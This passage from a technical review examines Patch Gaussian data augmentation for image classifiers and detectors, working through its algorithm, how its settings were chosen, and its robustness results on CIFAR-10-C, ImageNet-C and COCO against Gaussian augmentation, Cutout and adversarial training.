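Robey and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on the most harmful of a set of random changes that moved each pixel value by up to 8/255.

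| Training | Clean | Average over random changes | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Worst of random changes | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The last network resists random changes better than the adversarially trained one and loses only 0.6 points of clean accuracy, but it has no resistance to attack. The random changes have a typical length of about 1.0, less than half that of the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C.

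*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of comparison for 229 networks on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved resistance to both attacks and small random changes more than methods designed for random changes did, but it lowered clean accuracy. The other methods largely preserved clean accuracy but did not make networks resistant to attack.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment that progressively tightened a bottleneck inside vision transformers, a common type of image network. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy fell too. Adversarial robustness hardly changed, but it was low throughout and had little room to fall, so this is only weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

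### What a proof about attacks implies for noise

If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from an image, an adversary succeeds whenever the budget ε exceeds d. Gaussian noise of the same typical length in n dimensions has σ = ε/√n, so it crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−d√n/ε). If d is half of ε on a CIFAR-10 image, the adversary always succeeds, but the noise would have to land almost 28 standard deviations from its mean to cross the boundary. Even if a proof shows that accurate classifiers must fail under attack, they can therefore still be almost perfectly accurate under noise of the same length.

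Tsipras and colleagues' averaging classifier resists random noise much better than it resists attacks. A typical input lies at an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the classifier's decision boundary, so an attack of length 6 nearly always succeeds, while random noise of length 100 rarely changes the prediction.

Errors in noise imply vulnerability to attacks more strongly than the reverse. If a task made errors in noise unavoidable, then by the isoperimetric inequality, successful attacks on noisy images would be unavoidable too. But the proofs of a trade-off start from attacks, so they can't explain why Gaussian augmentation lowered clean accuracy in Lopes and colleagues' experiment.

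Ford and colleagues' measurements suggest more ordinary causes. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images, which suggests it had too little training data. On ImageNet, training with noise at σ = 0.4 lowered clean accuracy from 75.9% to 74.2% on test images and from 91.5% to 87.7% on training images. More data alone might not fix that, because accuracy also fell on the images the network was trained on.

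## How Patch Gaussian works

If noise on every pixel lowers clean accuracy even on training images, one option is to add noise to only part of each image. Lopes and colleagues got this idea by comparing Cutout with Gaussian augmentation. Cutout raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but did not make the classifier more robust to noise. Gaussian augmentation did make it more robust, but it lowered clean accuracy, and stronger training noise lowered it further.

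The contrast that motivated Patch Gaussian holds fully only on CIFAR-10 and is weaker on ImageNet. There, Cutout slightly lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 and left that of the larger ResNet-200 unchanged. The mildest Gaussian augmentation did not lower ResNet-200's clean accuracy either. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020), a later paper with the same lead author, describes Cutout as useful on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

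### The algorithm

Patch Gaussian treats each training image as follows, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

1. Pick a random pixel of the image as the centre of the patch.
2. Mark out a square of side W around it, and cut off whatever hangs over the image's borders.
3. Draw σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum.
4. Inside the square, add an independent normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to each of a pixel's three colour values.
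5. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

Patch Gaussian leaves the image's label unchanged and samples a new patch each time the network trains on the image. The patch size W is fixed on CIFAR-10, but in the selected ImageNet settings it is drawn uniformly up to a maximum.

For example, take a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image with W = 25 and a maximum σ of 1.0, and suppose the centre falls on column 10 and row 20, counting from 0. The square would run from column −2 to column 22 and from row 8 to row 32. After trimming, it covers columns 0 to 22 and rows 8 to 31, which is 552 of the 1,024 pixels. Suppose also that σ comes out as 0.4. An orange pixel at column 5 and row 12 then changes like this:

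| | Red | Green | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original value | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Noise | +0.44 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| Sum | 1.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| After clipping | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The pixel is now bright red. A pixel at column 5 and row 4 lies above the square and keeps its colour.

Lopes and colleagues also use the standard random flips and crops. They apply these before the noise on ImageNet but after it on CIFAR-10, where the crop can therefore remove a strip of the patch up to four pixels wide.

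### Between Gaussian augmentation and Cutout

With a very small W or σ, Patch Gaussian is almost the same as ordinary training. As W grows, it approaches Gaussian augmentation, and the two methods are identical once the square is twice as wide as the image, because it then covers the whole image wherever its centre falls. That width is 64 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 448 on ImageNet, where the networks take 224×224 images.

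As σ grows, Patch Gaussian approaches Cutout because strong noise pushes most values past 0 or 1, and clipping then erases the original value. The table shows this for single colour values. The last column gives the average difference that remains, after noise and clipping, between a light value of 0.8 and a dark value of 0.2, which start 0.6 apart.

| σ | Mid-grey values (0.5) that end up at 0 or 1 | Average difference between light and dark |
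| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | almost none | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 62% | 0.23 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 0.12 |

Even at σ = 1.0, large light and dark areas remain visible while fine detail disappears, whereas Cutout removes both. At that level, a single value varies randomly by about 0.42, which hides a difference of 0.23, but the average over a block of 5×5 pixels varies by only about 0.08. Since σ is drawn uniformly from zero up to the maximum, half of the patches have less than half the maximum noise. With a maximum of 1.0, one in ten has σ below 0.1.

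When σ is very large, Patch Gaussian turns the patch into random extreme colours, whereas Cutout fills it with one constant colour. Patch Gaussian is then closer to Random Erasing, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe as similar to Cutout but with random pixel values.

Lopes and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of W and σ, and report that clean accuracy moved towards that of Gaussian augmentation as W grew and towards that of Cutout as σ grew. In *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022), Duong, Zhou and colleagues trained 339 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, covering 16 values of W and 7 of σ, and compared how the networks' internal features responded to noisy images. Under some settings of their comparison, a map of the networks formed a grid, with W along one direction and σ along the other. This suggests that W and σ change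 a network in different ways, rather than both just adding more noise. But Duong and colleagues did not compare accuracy, and they write that how W and σ produce robustness "remains poorly understood".

### How much of the image the patch covers

Part of the square often falls outside the image, so how much of the image gets noise depends on the square's position as well as on W. The average share can be calculated from the published settings.

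Let L be the side of the image, and let the centre's position c along one side be uniform between 0 and L. If c is less than W/2, the square loses W/2 − c at that border. The average loss there is

(1/L) ∫₀^{W/2} (W/2 − c) dc = W²/(8L),

and the opposite border adds the same again. For W up to 2L, the average overlap along one side is therefore

W − W²/(4L).

The horizontal and vertical positions are independent, so the average share of the area is the square of this overlap divided by L. With w = W/L, that is

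(w − w²/4)².

When the patch width W is 25 and the image width L is 32, the average overlap along each side is 25 − 4.9 = 20.1 pixels, or 63% of the side, so the patch covers 40% of the image's area on average. A patch as wide as the image covers 56% of it on average.

When W is drawn uniformly up to a maximum, the share has to be averaged over W as well. If m is the maximum divided by L, the result is

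m²/3 − m³/8 + m⁴/80.

The table gives the shares for the settings Lopes and colleagues selected, all with a maximum σ of 1.0. Shake-shake is a second network design they used on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Dataset | W | Average share with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 40% |
| Shake-shake | CIFAR-10 | 26 | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | up to 250 | 26% |
| ResNet-200 | ImageNet | up to 350 | 41% |

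A 16-pixel Cutout square covers 19% of a CIFAR-10 image on average, about half as much as the patch used for the Wide ResNet.

Lopes and colleagues give ResNet-200's selected patch size as 350 in one place, but their list of settings gives 350 as the maximum. A patch that was always 350 pixels wide would cover 91% of the image on average. When W is drawn at random up to 350, the amount of noise varies widely between images. About one draw in five gives a patch that covers less than a tenth of the image on average, and two in five give one that covers more than half. About 4% of images get noise everywhere, so ResNet-200's training includes some ordinary Gaussian augmentation.

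The Wide ResNet's training images vary less. The patch covers between 17% and 61% of each one, so none is entirely noisy. In the tests with Gaussian noise, every pixel is noisy, so the network has to generalize from noisy patches to entirely noisy images. This may be easy for this type of network because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

The same patch size W can add different amounts of noise in different papers. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues keep the whole patch inside the image, and so do Duong and colleagues. A 25-pixel patch then always covers 61% of the image, compared with an average of 40% when the patch can extend past the edge, and a 32-pixel patch is the same as Gaussian augmentation. With Cutout, keeping the square inside the image worked for DeVries and Taylor only when they applied it to half of the training images. Letting the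 patch extend past the edge may matter less for Patch Gaussian, because a low σ already leaves some images almost clean.

### How the settings were chosen

Lopes and colleagues wanted the most robust network that was still accurate on clean images. For each network design and augmentation, they set a minimum clean accuracy Z, discarded every trained network below it, and picked the one with the highest

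relative robustness = (average accuracy on noisy images) − (clean accuracy).

The average is over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. If no network reached Z, they generally chose the one with the highest clean accuracy, whatever its robustness.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Z | Clean accuracy, selected Gaussian augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet | 96.2% | 96.5% | 94.1% |
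| Shake-shake | 96.8% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-200 | 78.6% | 78.5% | 78.7% |

On CIFAR-10, Z is higher than the clean accuracy from ordinary training, so any network that passes has gained clean accuracy. Some Patch Gaussian networks passed and were also much more robust to noise. On ImageNet, Z is slightly lower than the clean accuracy from ordinary training, so a network can pass despite losing a little clean accuracy.

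The clean accuracy Patch Gaussian keeps therefore depends partly on Z. When Lopes and colleagues lowered Z to 74.6% for ResNet-50, the rule selected a larger maximum patch (W up to 400, σ up to 0.8). Clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.6%, and corruption robustness improved. So for this network, choosing among Patch Gaussian settings still involves a trade-off between clean accuracy and corruption robustness.

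The rule also makes the comparison with Gaussian augmentation uneven. In three of the four networks, no version trained with noise over the whole image reached Z, so Lopes and colleagues used the most accurate one, which had the mildest noise they tried (σ up to 0.1). They therefore chose Patch Gaussian's settings for robustness and Gaussian augmentation's settings for clean accuracy. Before clipping, the average squared noise in the Wide ResNet's training images is about 40 times as large with Patch Gaussian as with the selected Gaussian augmentation, even though the patch covers only 40% of the image. Comparing strong noise in one part of the image with weak noise everywhere can't separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the noise level.

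Above Z, the formula slightly favours lower clean accuracy. Suppose one network scores 97.0% on clean images and 60.0% on noisy ones, and another scores 96.5% and 59.8%. The first is better on both, but its relative robustness is −37.0 points and the second's is −36.7, so the rule selects the second. This probably matters little for Patch Gaussian, because robustness to noise varies far more between settings than clean accuracy does. It may matter more for Cutout, which has little effect on noise robustness. For the Wide ResNet, the rule selected a 12-pixel Cutout square, although the usual 16-pixel square gave higher clean accuracy and a much lower mCE.

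A more serious weakness is that Lopes and colleagues used "the clean test data" both to apply the minimum accuracy and to report clean accuracy. Choosing among many networks this way favours those that happen to do well on those images. The standard error is about 0.18 points for an accuracy near 96.5% on 10,000 test images, and about 0.19 for one near 76% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The Wide ResNet's reported gain in clean accuracy from Patch Gaussian is only 0.4 points. Differences between the networks are somewhat more reliable than these standard errors suggest, because all the networks were tested on the same images, but a gain this small could still be partly due to selection. Selection could not explain the large gains in robustness to noise.

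Lopes and colleagues could have avoided the problem by setting aside some training images. DeVries and Taylor chose the size of their Cutout square using a held-out tenth of the training set, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues later held out 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

Lopes and colleagues selected on Gaussian noise rather than the full set of benchmark corruptions, which they argue prevents overfitting to the benchmark. They cite Ford and colleagues for a correlation between robustness to Gaussian noise and mCE. But the benchmark also includes Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation that starts at 0.08 according to *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on noise resistance that reuses the benchmark's noise corruptions. It therefore overlaps with the noise that Lopes and colleagues used in training and selection. Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of their overall benchmark score. As with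 Gaussian augmentation, the fairest test of Patch Gaussian is the score without the noise corruptions.

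## Patch Gaussian's results in classification and object detection

Lopes and colleagues compared Patch Gaussian with ordinary training and with adding noise to the whole image, using four classifiers and one object detector. With Patch Gaussian, all four classifiers became more robust to corruptions, and the detector became more robust to Gaussian noise, the only corruption they tested it on. Clean accuracy held steady or improved for every model except ResNet-50 on ImageNet. None of these tests measured resistance to adversarial attacks.

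### CIFAR-10

The two CIFAR-10 networks were Wide ResNet-28-10, trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), and Shake-shake-112, trained for 600. Each mCE is relative to the ordinary network of the same design.

| Augmentation | Wide ResNet: clean | mCE | mCE without noise | Shake-shake: clean | mCE | mCE without noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary) | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 96.8% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
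| Cutout, selected size | 96.8% | 1.265 | 1.185 | 97.1% | 0.946 | 0.930 |
| Cutout, 16 pixels | 97.0% | 1.002 | 0.953 | 97.5% | 0.912 | 0.872 |
| Gaussian | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 | 94.6% | 0.977 | 1.111 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 | 97.2% | 0.713 | 0.776 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 1.049 | 1.157 | – | – | – |

Patch Gaussian has the lowest mCE on both designs, with or without the noise corruptions, and its clean accuracy is 0.4 points higher than with ordinary training. Gaussian augmentation loses more than 2 points of clean accuracy on both designs and makes Shake-shake worse on corruptions other than noise.

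The average score on the noise corruptions alone follows from the two mCE columns. Three of the fifteen corruptions are noise, so that average is

5 × mCE − 4 × (mCE without noise).

This gives 0.55 with Patch Gaussian and 0.46 with Gaussian augmentation for the Wide ResNet, and 0.46 and 0.44 for Shake-shake. Gaussian augmentation therefore did slightly better on noise, and Patch Gaussian's whole advantage over it on CIFAR-10-C comes from blur, weather and digital corruptions. Training on noise that resembles the benchmark's noise can't explain that advantage.

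On clean images, Cutout with the usual 16-pixel square beat Patch Gaussian by 0.4 points on the Wide ResNet and 0.3 on Shake-shake, so it is still the better choice for someone who cares only about clean CIFAR-10 images. The paper's abstract describes Cutout as improving clean accuracy but not robustness, which fits the Wide ResNet better than Shake-shake, where the 16-pixel square lowered the score without noise to 0.872.

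The adversarially trained Wide ResNet had the lowest clean accuracy and a higher mCE than ordinary training. This agrees with Kireev and colleagues' finding that the usual ℓ∞ budget is too large to help with common corruptions.

### Two different results on ImageNet

The ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-200, share a design but differ in depth, and both trained for 90 epochs. The scores below use the released ImageNet-C files, with AlexNet as the reference. The last row shows a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs and copies repainted in other styles, then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs.

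| Augmentation | ResNet-50: clean | mCE | mCE without noise | ResNet-200: clean | mCE | mCE without noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary) | 76.4% | 0.753 | 0.763 | 78.6% | 0.675 | 0.686 |
| Cutout | 76.2% | 0.758 | 0.766 | 78.6% | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | 75.6% | 0.739 | 0.754 | 78.7% | 0.658 | 0.678 |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.2 | – | – | – | 78.1% | 0.644 | 0.665 |
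| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 0.714 | 0.736 | 78.7% | 0.604 | 0.634 |
| Repainted images | 76.7% | 0.738 | 0.731 | – | – | – |

With ResNet-200, Patch Gaussian lowered the mCE by about a tenth. Clean accuracy rose by 0.1 points, or 50 images out of 50,000, which is small enough to treat as unchanged.

Mild Gaussian augmentation also reached 78.7% with this network and lowered the mCE to 0.658, so there was no trade-off at that noise level for Patch Gaussian to overcome. The trade-off appeared when Lopes and colleagues doubled the maximum noise, which reduced clean accuracy to 78.1% and the mCE to 0.644. Patch Gaussian achieved a much lower mCE than mild Gaussian augmentation at the same clean accuracy.

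ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.0%, the minimum that the selection rule allowed for this network. A result near the minimum would be expected if more robust settings reduce clean accuracy more, because the rule would then select a network close to that limit. Patch Gaussian still beat Gaussian augmentation on both measures.

The abstract says that models trained with Patch Gaussian reach the state of the art on both benchmarks "while also improving accuracy on clean data", but that isn't true of ResNet-50. The paper's conclusion limits the joint improvement to models that are "large relative to the dataset size", and gives ResNet-200 and the CIFAR-10 networks as examples.

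For ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian's claim to the state of the art also depends on the noise corruptions. When these are excluded, the network trained on repainted images had a lower mCE than Patch Gaussian (0.731 against 0.736). It was also 0.7 percentage points more accurate on clean images. Lopes and colleagues also compared a stronger version of Patch Gaussian with the repainted-image network before fine-tuning. Both had an mCE of 0.693. Patch Gaussian was more accurate on clean images (75.6% against 74.6%), but the other network had a lower mCE when noise was excluded (0.699 against 0.718).

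### Does a larger network remove the cost?

The ImageNet results give some support to the qualification about model size. The best comparison uses mild Gaussian augmentation, because both networks were trained with the same noise (σ up to 0.1). ResNet-50 lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy and ResNet-200 lost none. Since the data and method were the same, this suggests that part of ResNet-50's loss came from limits of the model. Ford and colleagues found that strong noise lowered accuracy even on ImageNet training images, which also suggests that the model was a limit.

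The Patch Gaussian runs fit this too, although the settings differ. ResNet-200's clean accuracy could fall by at most 0.1 points from its ordinary level, compared with 0.4 for ResNet-50. Even with the stricter limit, ResNet-200 tolerated larger patches. Its selected size was 350 pixels, while the maximum for ResNet-50 was 250.

Network size can't be the whole explanation, however. Lopes and colleagues count both CIFAR-10 networks as large for their dataset, yet the same mild noise lowered the accuracy of both by more than 2 points, possibly because a small image has fewer pixels over which a network can average out the noise.

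### Scores by corruption

Lopes and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on twelve corruptions without the extra file compression. The scores are relative to an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, so a value below 1 means fewer errors than that network makes. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| Corruption | Gaussian | Patch Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise (average of three) | 0.621 | 0.580 |
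| Defocus blur | 0.950 | 0.922 |
| Zoom blur | 0.999 | 0.963 |
| Frost | 0.919 | 0.976 |
| Fog | 1.073 | 0.978 |
| Brightness | 1.019 | 0.990 |
| Contrast | 1.051 | 0.956 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| Pixelation | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| JPEG compression | 0.966 | 0.998 |
| All twelve | 0.898 | 0.872 |
| Without noise | 0.991 | 0.969 |

Compared with ordinary training, Gaussian augmentation raised the error on fog, contrast and brightness, while Patch Gaussian slightly lowered it on all three. Patch Gaussian did worse than Gaussian augmentation on frost, elastic distortion and JPEG compression.

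About four fifths of Patch Gaussian's gain for ResNet-50 comes from the three noise corruptions, and the remaining nine improved by only 3% on average. ResNet-200's mCE fell from 0.881 to 0.736 overall and from 0.883 to 0.818 excluding noise, so noise accounts for a smaller share of its gain, about two thirds. On CIFAR-10-C, noise accounts for less than half of the gain.

### Which differences could be chance?

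A network's accuracy varies slightly between training runs because its starting weights and the order of the images are random. Lopes and colleagues report no error bars, so the size of this variation has to be estimated from other papers. DeVries and Taylor trained the same Wide ResNet design five times with ordinary training and five times with Cutout, and its clean error varied by ±0.08 and ±0.16 points respectively. If these are standard deviations, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 points from chance alone.

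That spread is clearly too small to explain Gaussian augmentation's loss of 2.1 points on CIFAR-10. Patch Gaussian's gain of 0.4 points is less certain, because it is only about twice the spread and Lopes and colleagues chose the settings using the same test images. Shake-shake shows the same gain, which makes it somewhat more credible. The results are good evidence that Patch Gaussian does not noticeably lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but weaker evidence that it raises accuracy.

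Patch Gaussian's gains in corruption robustness are much larger than chance variation. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie retrained Patch Gaussian networks several times and measured their average error on corrupted images.

| Network and test set | Runs | Ordinary training | Patch Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
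| Wide ResNet-40-2, CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 27.0 ± 0.6% | 17.0 ± 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 5 | 58.1 ± 0.4% | 49.3 ± 0.2% |

These are the fifteen standard corruptions, including noise. Mintun and colleagues applied them in memory, so file compression did not hide any of the benefit on noise.

The spread on single corruptions can be much larger. On one noise-like corruption from outside the benchmark, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had an error of 42.9 ± 5.1%. This spread may help explain why the Wide ResNet scored 1.265 with a 12-pixel Cutout square but 1.002 with a 16-pixel one, a strangely large difference for such a small change. It also makes the scores depend on the choice of reference network. If the ordinary Wide ResNet in the 2019 experiments was unusually bad at noise, all the other noise scores look better than they should. This problem affects the scores without noise less.

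### Combinations with other methods

Lopes and colleagues combined Patch Gaussian with three other methods for improving classifiers. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the right answer. DropBlock blanks out connected regions of the network's internal features during training, a little like Cutout does with regions of the image. AutoAugment applies combinations of image changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, that an automatic search found to work well.

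The table gives each ResNet-50 score without Patch Gaussian and then with it, on the uncompressed corruptions.

| Combined with | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 76.4% → 76.0% | 1.00 → 0.872 | 1.00 → 0.969 |
| Label smoothing | 76.7% → 76.5% | 1.01 → 0.868 | 1.01 → 0.966 |
| DropBlock | 76.3% → 75.7% | 0.971 → 0.870 | 0.974 → 0.961 |
| AutoAugment, 180 epochs | 77.0% → 77.3% | 0.855 → 0.779 | 0.882 → 0.863 |

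Patch Gaussian lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points in all three comparisons at 90 epochs. Any one of these losses could be chance, but three in the same direction suggest that the drop for ResNet-50 is real. With label smoothing, Patch Gaussian reaches a final accuracy of 76.5%, slightly above ordinary training but below label smoothing alone.

The benefits of DropBlock and Patch Gaussian also overlap, so combining them gains less than the sum of their separate gains. DropBlock alone lowered the score without noise to 0.974, Patch Gaussian alone to 0.969, and the two together to 0.961. Lopes and colleagues also tried a stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This reduced clean accuracy to 74.9% and raised the mCE to 1.02, so restraining the network more does not by itself reproduce Patch Gaussian's effect.

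Patch Gaussian improved ResNet-50's clean accuracy only when combined with AutoAugment, and the gain was 0.3 points. Those networks also trained for twice as long and with milder noise, with σ up to 0.5 in a 150-pixel patch. Any of these differences could explain the gain, which is small enough that it may partly be chance. Still, the result suggests that a network of this size need not always lose accuracy.

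AutoAugment's image changes can resemble the benchmark's corruptions, which would inflate the scores. Lopes and colleagues therefore removed contrast changes and one kind of colour processing, though they acknowledge that other operations might still overlap. Any remaining overlap is less of a problem for judging Patch Gaussian, because both networks in the comparison used the same version of AutoAugment.

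### Object detection on COCO

An object detector has to find every object in a picture, draw a box around each one and name its class. Lopes and colleagues used RetinaNet, a detector from Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*. It works in three steps:

1. A backbone, here ResNet-50, turns the image into feature maps at several scales, so that the detector can find both small and large objects.
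2. At each position on each map, the detector considers nine candidate boxes of different sizes and shapes.
3. One small network estimates which class of object, if any, is in each candidate box. Another adjusts the box with four numbers to fit the object better.

Most candidate boxes contain only background, and their many small losses can drown out the few boxes with objects. RetinaNet therefore trains with the focal loss,

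−(1 − p)^γ log p,

where p is the probability that the detector gives to the right answer. Lopes and colleagues set γ to 1.5. A box with p = 0.9 then counts about 32 times less than it would under the usual loss −log p, so training concentrates on the boxes that the detector finds difficult.

The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). It depends first on how well a predicted box fits the true one, measured by the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

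For each class, the evaluation ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. If an image set contains two dogs and the ranked predictions are right, wrong and right, precision is 1 when the detector finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, so average precision is about 0.83.

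The COCO version of mAP averages this over all classes and ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. The shifted box in the example counts as correct at four of these thresholds. A detector's score therefore depends on how precisely it places boxes as well as on whether it names objects correctly.

Lopes and colleagues trained each detector on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They trained for 150 epochs on images resized to 640×640 pixels, with random mirroring as the only other augmentation. They then tested the detectors on clean validation images and on the same images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25.

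| Test images | Training | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects | IoU 0.50 | IoU 0.75 | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Ordinary | 15.6 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 50.8 | 35.6 | 33.2 |
| Clean | Gaussian | 13.1 | 32.6 | 44.0 | 45.7 | 31.2 | 29.3 |
| Clean | Patch Gaussian | 16.1 | 37.9 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 36.5 | 34.2 |
| Noisy | Ordinary | 4.5 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
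| Noisy | Gaussian | 9.9 | 28.1 | 41.0 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 26.1 |
| Noisy | Patch Gaussian | 10.1 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 27.2 | 26.1 |

Patch Gaussian matched Gaussian augmentation's mAP under noise and was 4.9 points better on clean images. The ordinary detector's mAP fell under noise to about a third of its value on clean images.

The paper's text gives Gaussian augmentation's loss on clean images as 2.9 points, but the scores in the table differ by 3.9 (33.2 − 29.3). The table is probably right, because the losses by object size and IoU threshold range from 2.5 to 5.1, and most are above 4.

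Patch Gaussian's gain of 1.0 on clean images is harder to judge without repeated runs. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) points out that the mAP from a single run can vary with the random seed, which matters most when the improvement is small. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) trained detectors on aerial images of vehicles and reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 in mAP at an IoU of 0.50 over five seeds. If RetinaNet on COCO varies about as much, a gain of 1.0 is probably more than chance. The differences of 0.1 to 0.6 between Patch Gaussian and Gaussian augmentation on noisy images mean little.

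The gain may also depend on the training recipe. A detector that sees the same images 150 times, varied only by mirroring, can easily overfit, so almost any suitable augmentation might help. Lopes and colleagues did not test Cutout on COCO, a comparison that would have shown whether the noise mattered for clean accuracy. Their list of selected settings also omits the patch size and noise level for the detectors, so it is unclear how closely the training noise matched the test noise.

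### COCO-C and other detection studies

The detection experiment used only Gaussian noise, so it can't show whether Patch Gaussian helps detectors with blur, weather or digital corruptions. About a month later, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced a suitable test, COCO-C. It applies the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, at five severities each, to the COCO validation images. The main score is the mAP averaged over all 75 versions. Dividing it by the clean mAP gives the share of performance a detector keeps on corrupted images.

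The score of an ordinary RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone fell by half, from 35.6 on clean images to 17.8 on COCO-C. COCO-C has the same rule as ImageNet-C against training on its corruptions, so the fair score for Patch Gaussian would be the one that excludes the noise corruptions.

Michaelis and colleagues tried to make detectors more robust by repainting the training images in the styles of random paintings. They tested this with the Faster R-CNN detector on COCO and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

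| Training images | COCO: clean | COCO: corrupted | Cityscapes: clean | Cityscapes: corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| Repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 |

Replacing every training image with a repainted copy greatly reduced performance on clean images, and on COCO it also reduced performance on corrupted ones. Training on both the original and repainted images worked much better. On Cityscapes this barely reduced clean performance, while on COCO it lowered clean mAP by 1.7 points and raised corrupted mAP by 2.2. Patch Gaussian differs from Gaussian augmentation in a similar way, since a network loses less clean performance when its training data still includes unaltered images or parts of images.

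The timing of the augmentation also matters. Detectors usually start from a backbone already trained on ImageNet, but a more robust backbone doesn't necessarily produce a better detector. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, tested this with backbones trained by AdvProp. One had ImageNet accuracy 0.6 points higher and mCE 6.1 points lower than its ordinary version, but the resulting detectors were no better on COCO or COCO-C because the benefit faded during the later training on COCO. Patch Gaussian's classification results are therefore weak evidence about detectors that only start from a Patch Gaussian backbone. Lopes and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the noise while training the detector itself.

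Chen and colleagues then used adversarial images to train detectors. For each image, they made one attack on the class predictions and another on the boxes, and trained on whichever raised the total loss more. As in AdvProp, they kept separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images. Clean mAP rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points and COCO-C mAP by 0.8 to 3.8, depending on the detector. So a detector can improve on both clean images and a full range of corruptions without training on those corruptions.

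Corruptions still degrade recent detectors. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the mAP of three YOLO models and RT-DETR fell steadily as corruptions became more severe. *Differences in Detection* (2026) tested a detector with a backbone designed for robustness and found that medium Gaussian noise still affected it strongly.

Of the later methods here, OA-Mix is the most similar to Patch Gaussian, as it also changes different parts of an image in different ways. Lee, Hong and colleagues designed it because a change to the whole image can spoil some objects more than others (*Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection*, 2023). OA-Mix divides the image into objects, background and random boxes, and applies a separate colour or spatial change to each. It then blends the result with the original image, keeping more of the original for objects that stand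 out less. Lee and colleagues compared OA-Mix with other augmentations on corrupted Cityscapes images.

| Augmentation | Clean | Gaussian noise | All fifteen corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary) | 42.2 | 0.5 | 15.4 |
| Cutout | 42.5 | 0.6 | 15.7 |
| AugMix | 39.5 | 5.0 | 18.1 |
| Repainted images | 36.3 | 4.8 | 17.2 |
| OA-Mix | 42.7 | 7.2 | 20.8 |

Cutout again helped a little on clean images and hardly at all under noise. AugMix and repainting made the detector more robust but lowered its clean score, while OA-Mix improved both. This supports the idea that changing an image region by region can protect clean performance. The evidence is indirect, because OA-Mix also differs from the other methods in the image changes it uses and how it blends them, and Lee and colleagues did not compare it with Patch Gaussian.

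## Frequency analysis of what noise training discards

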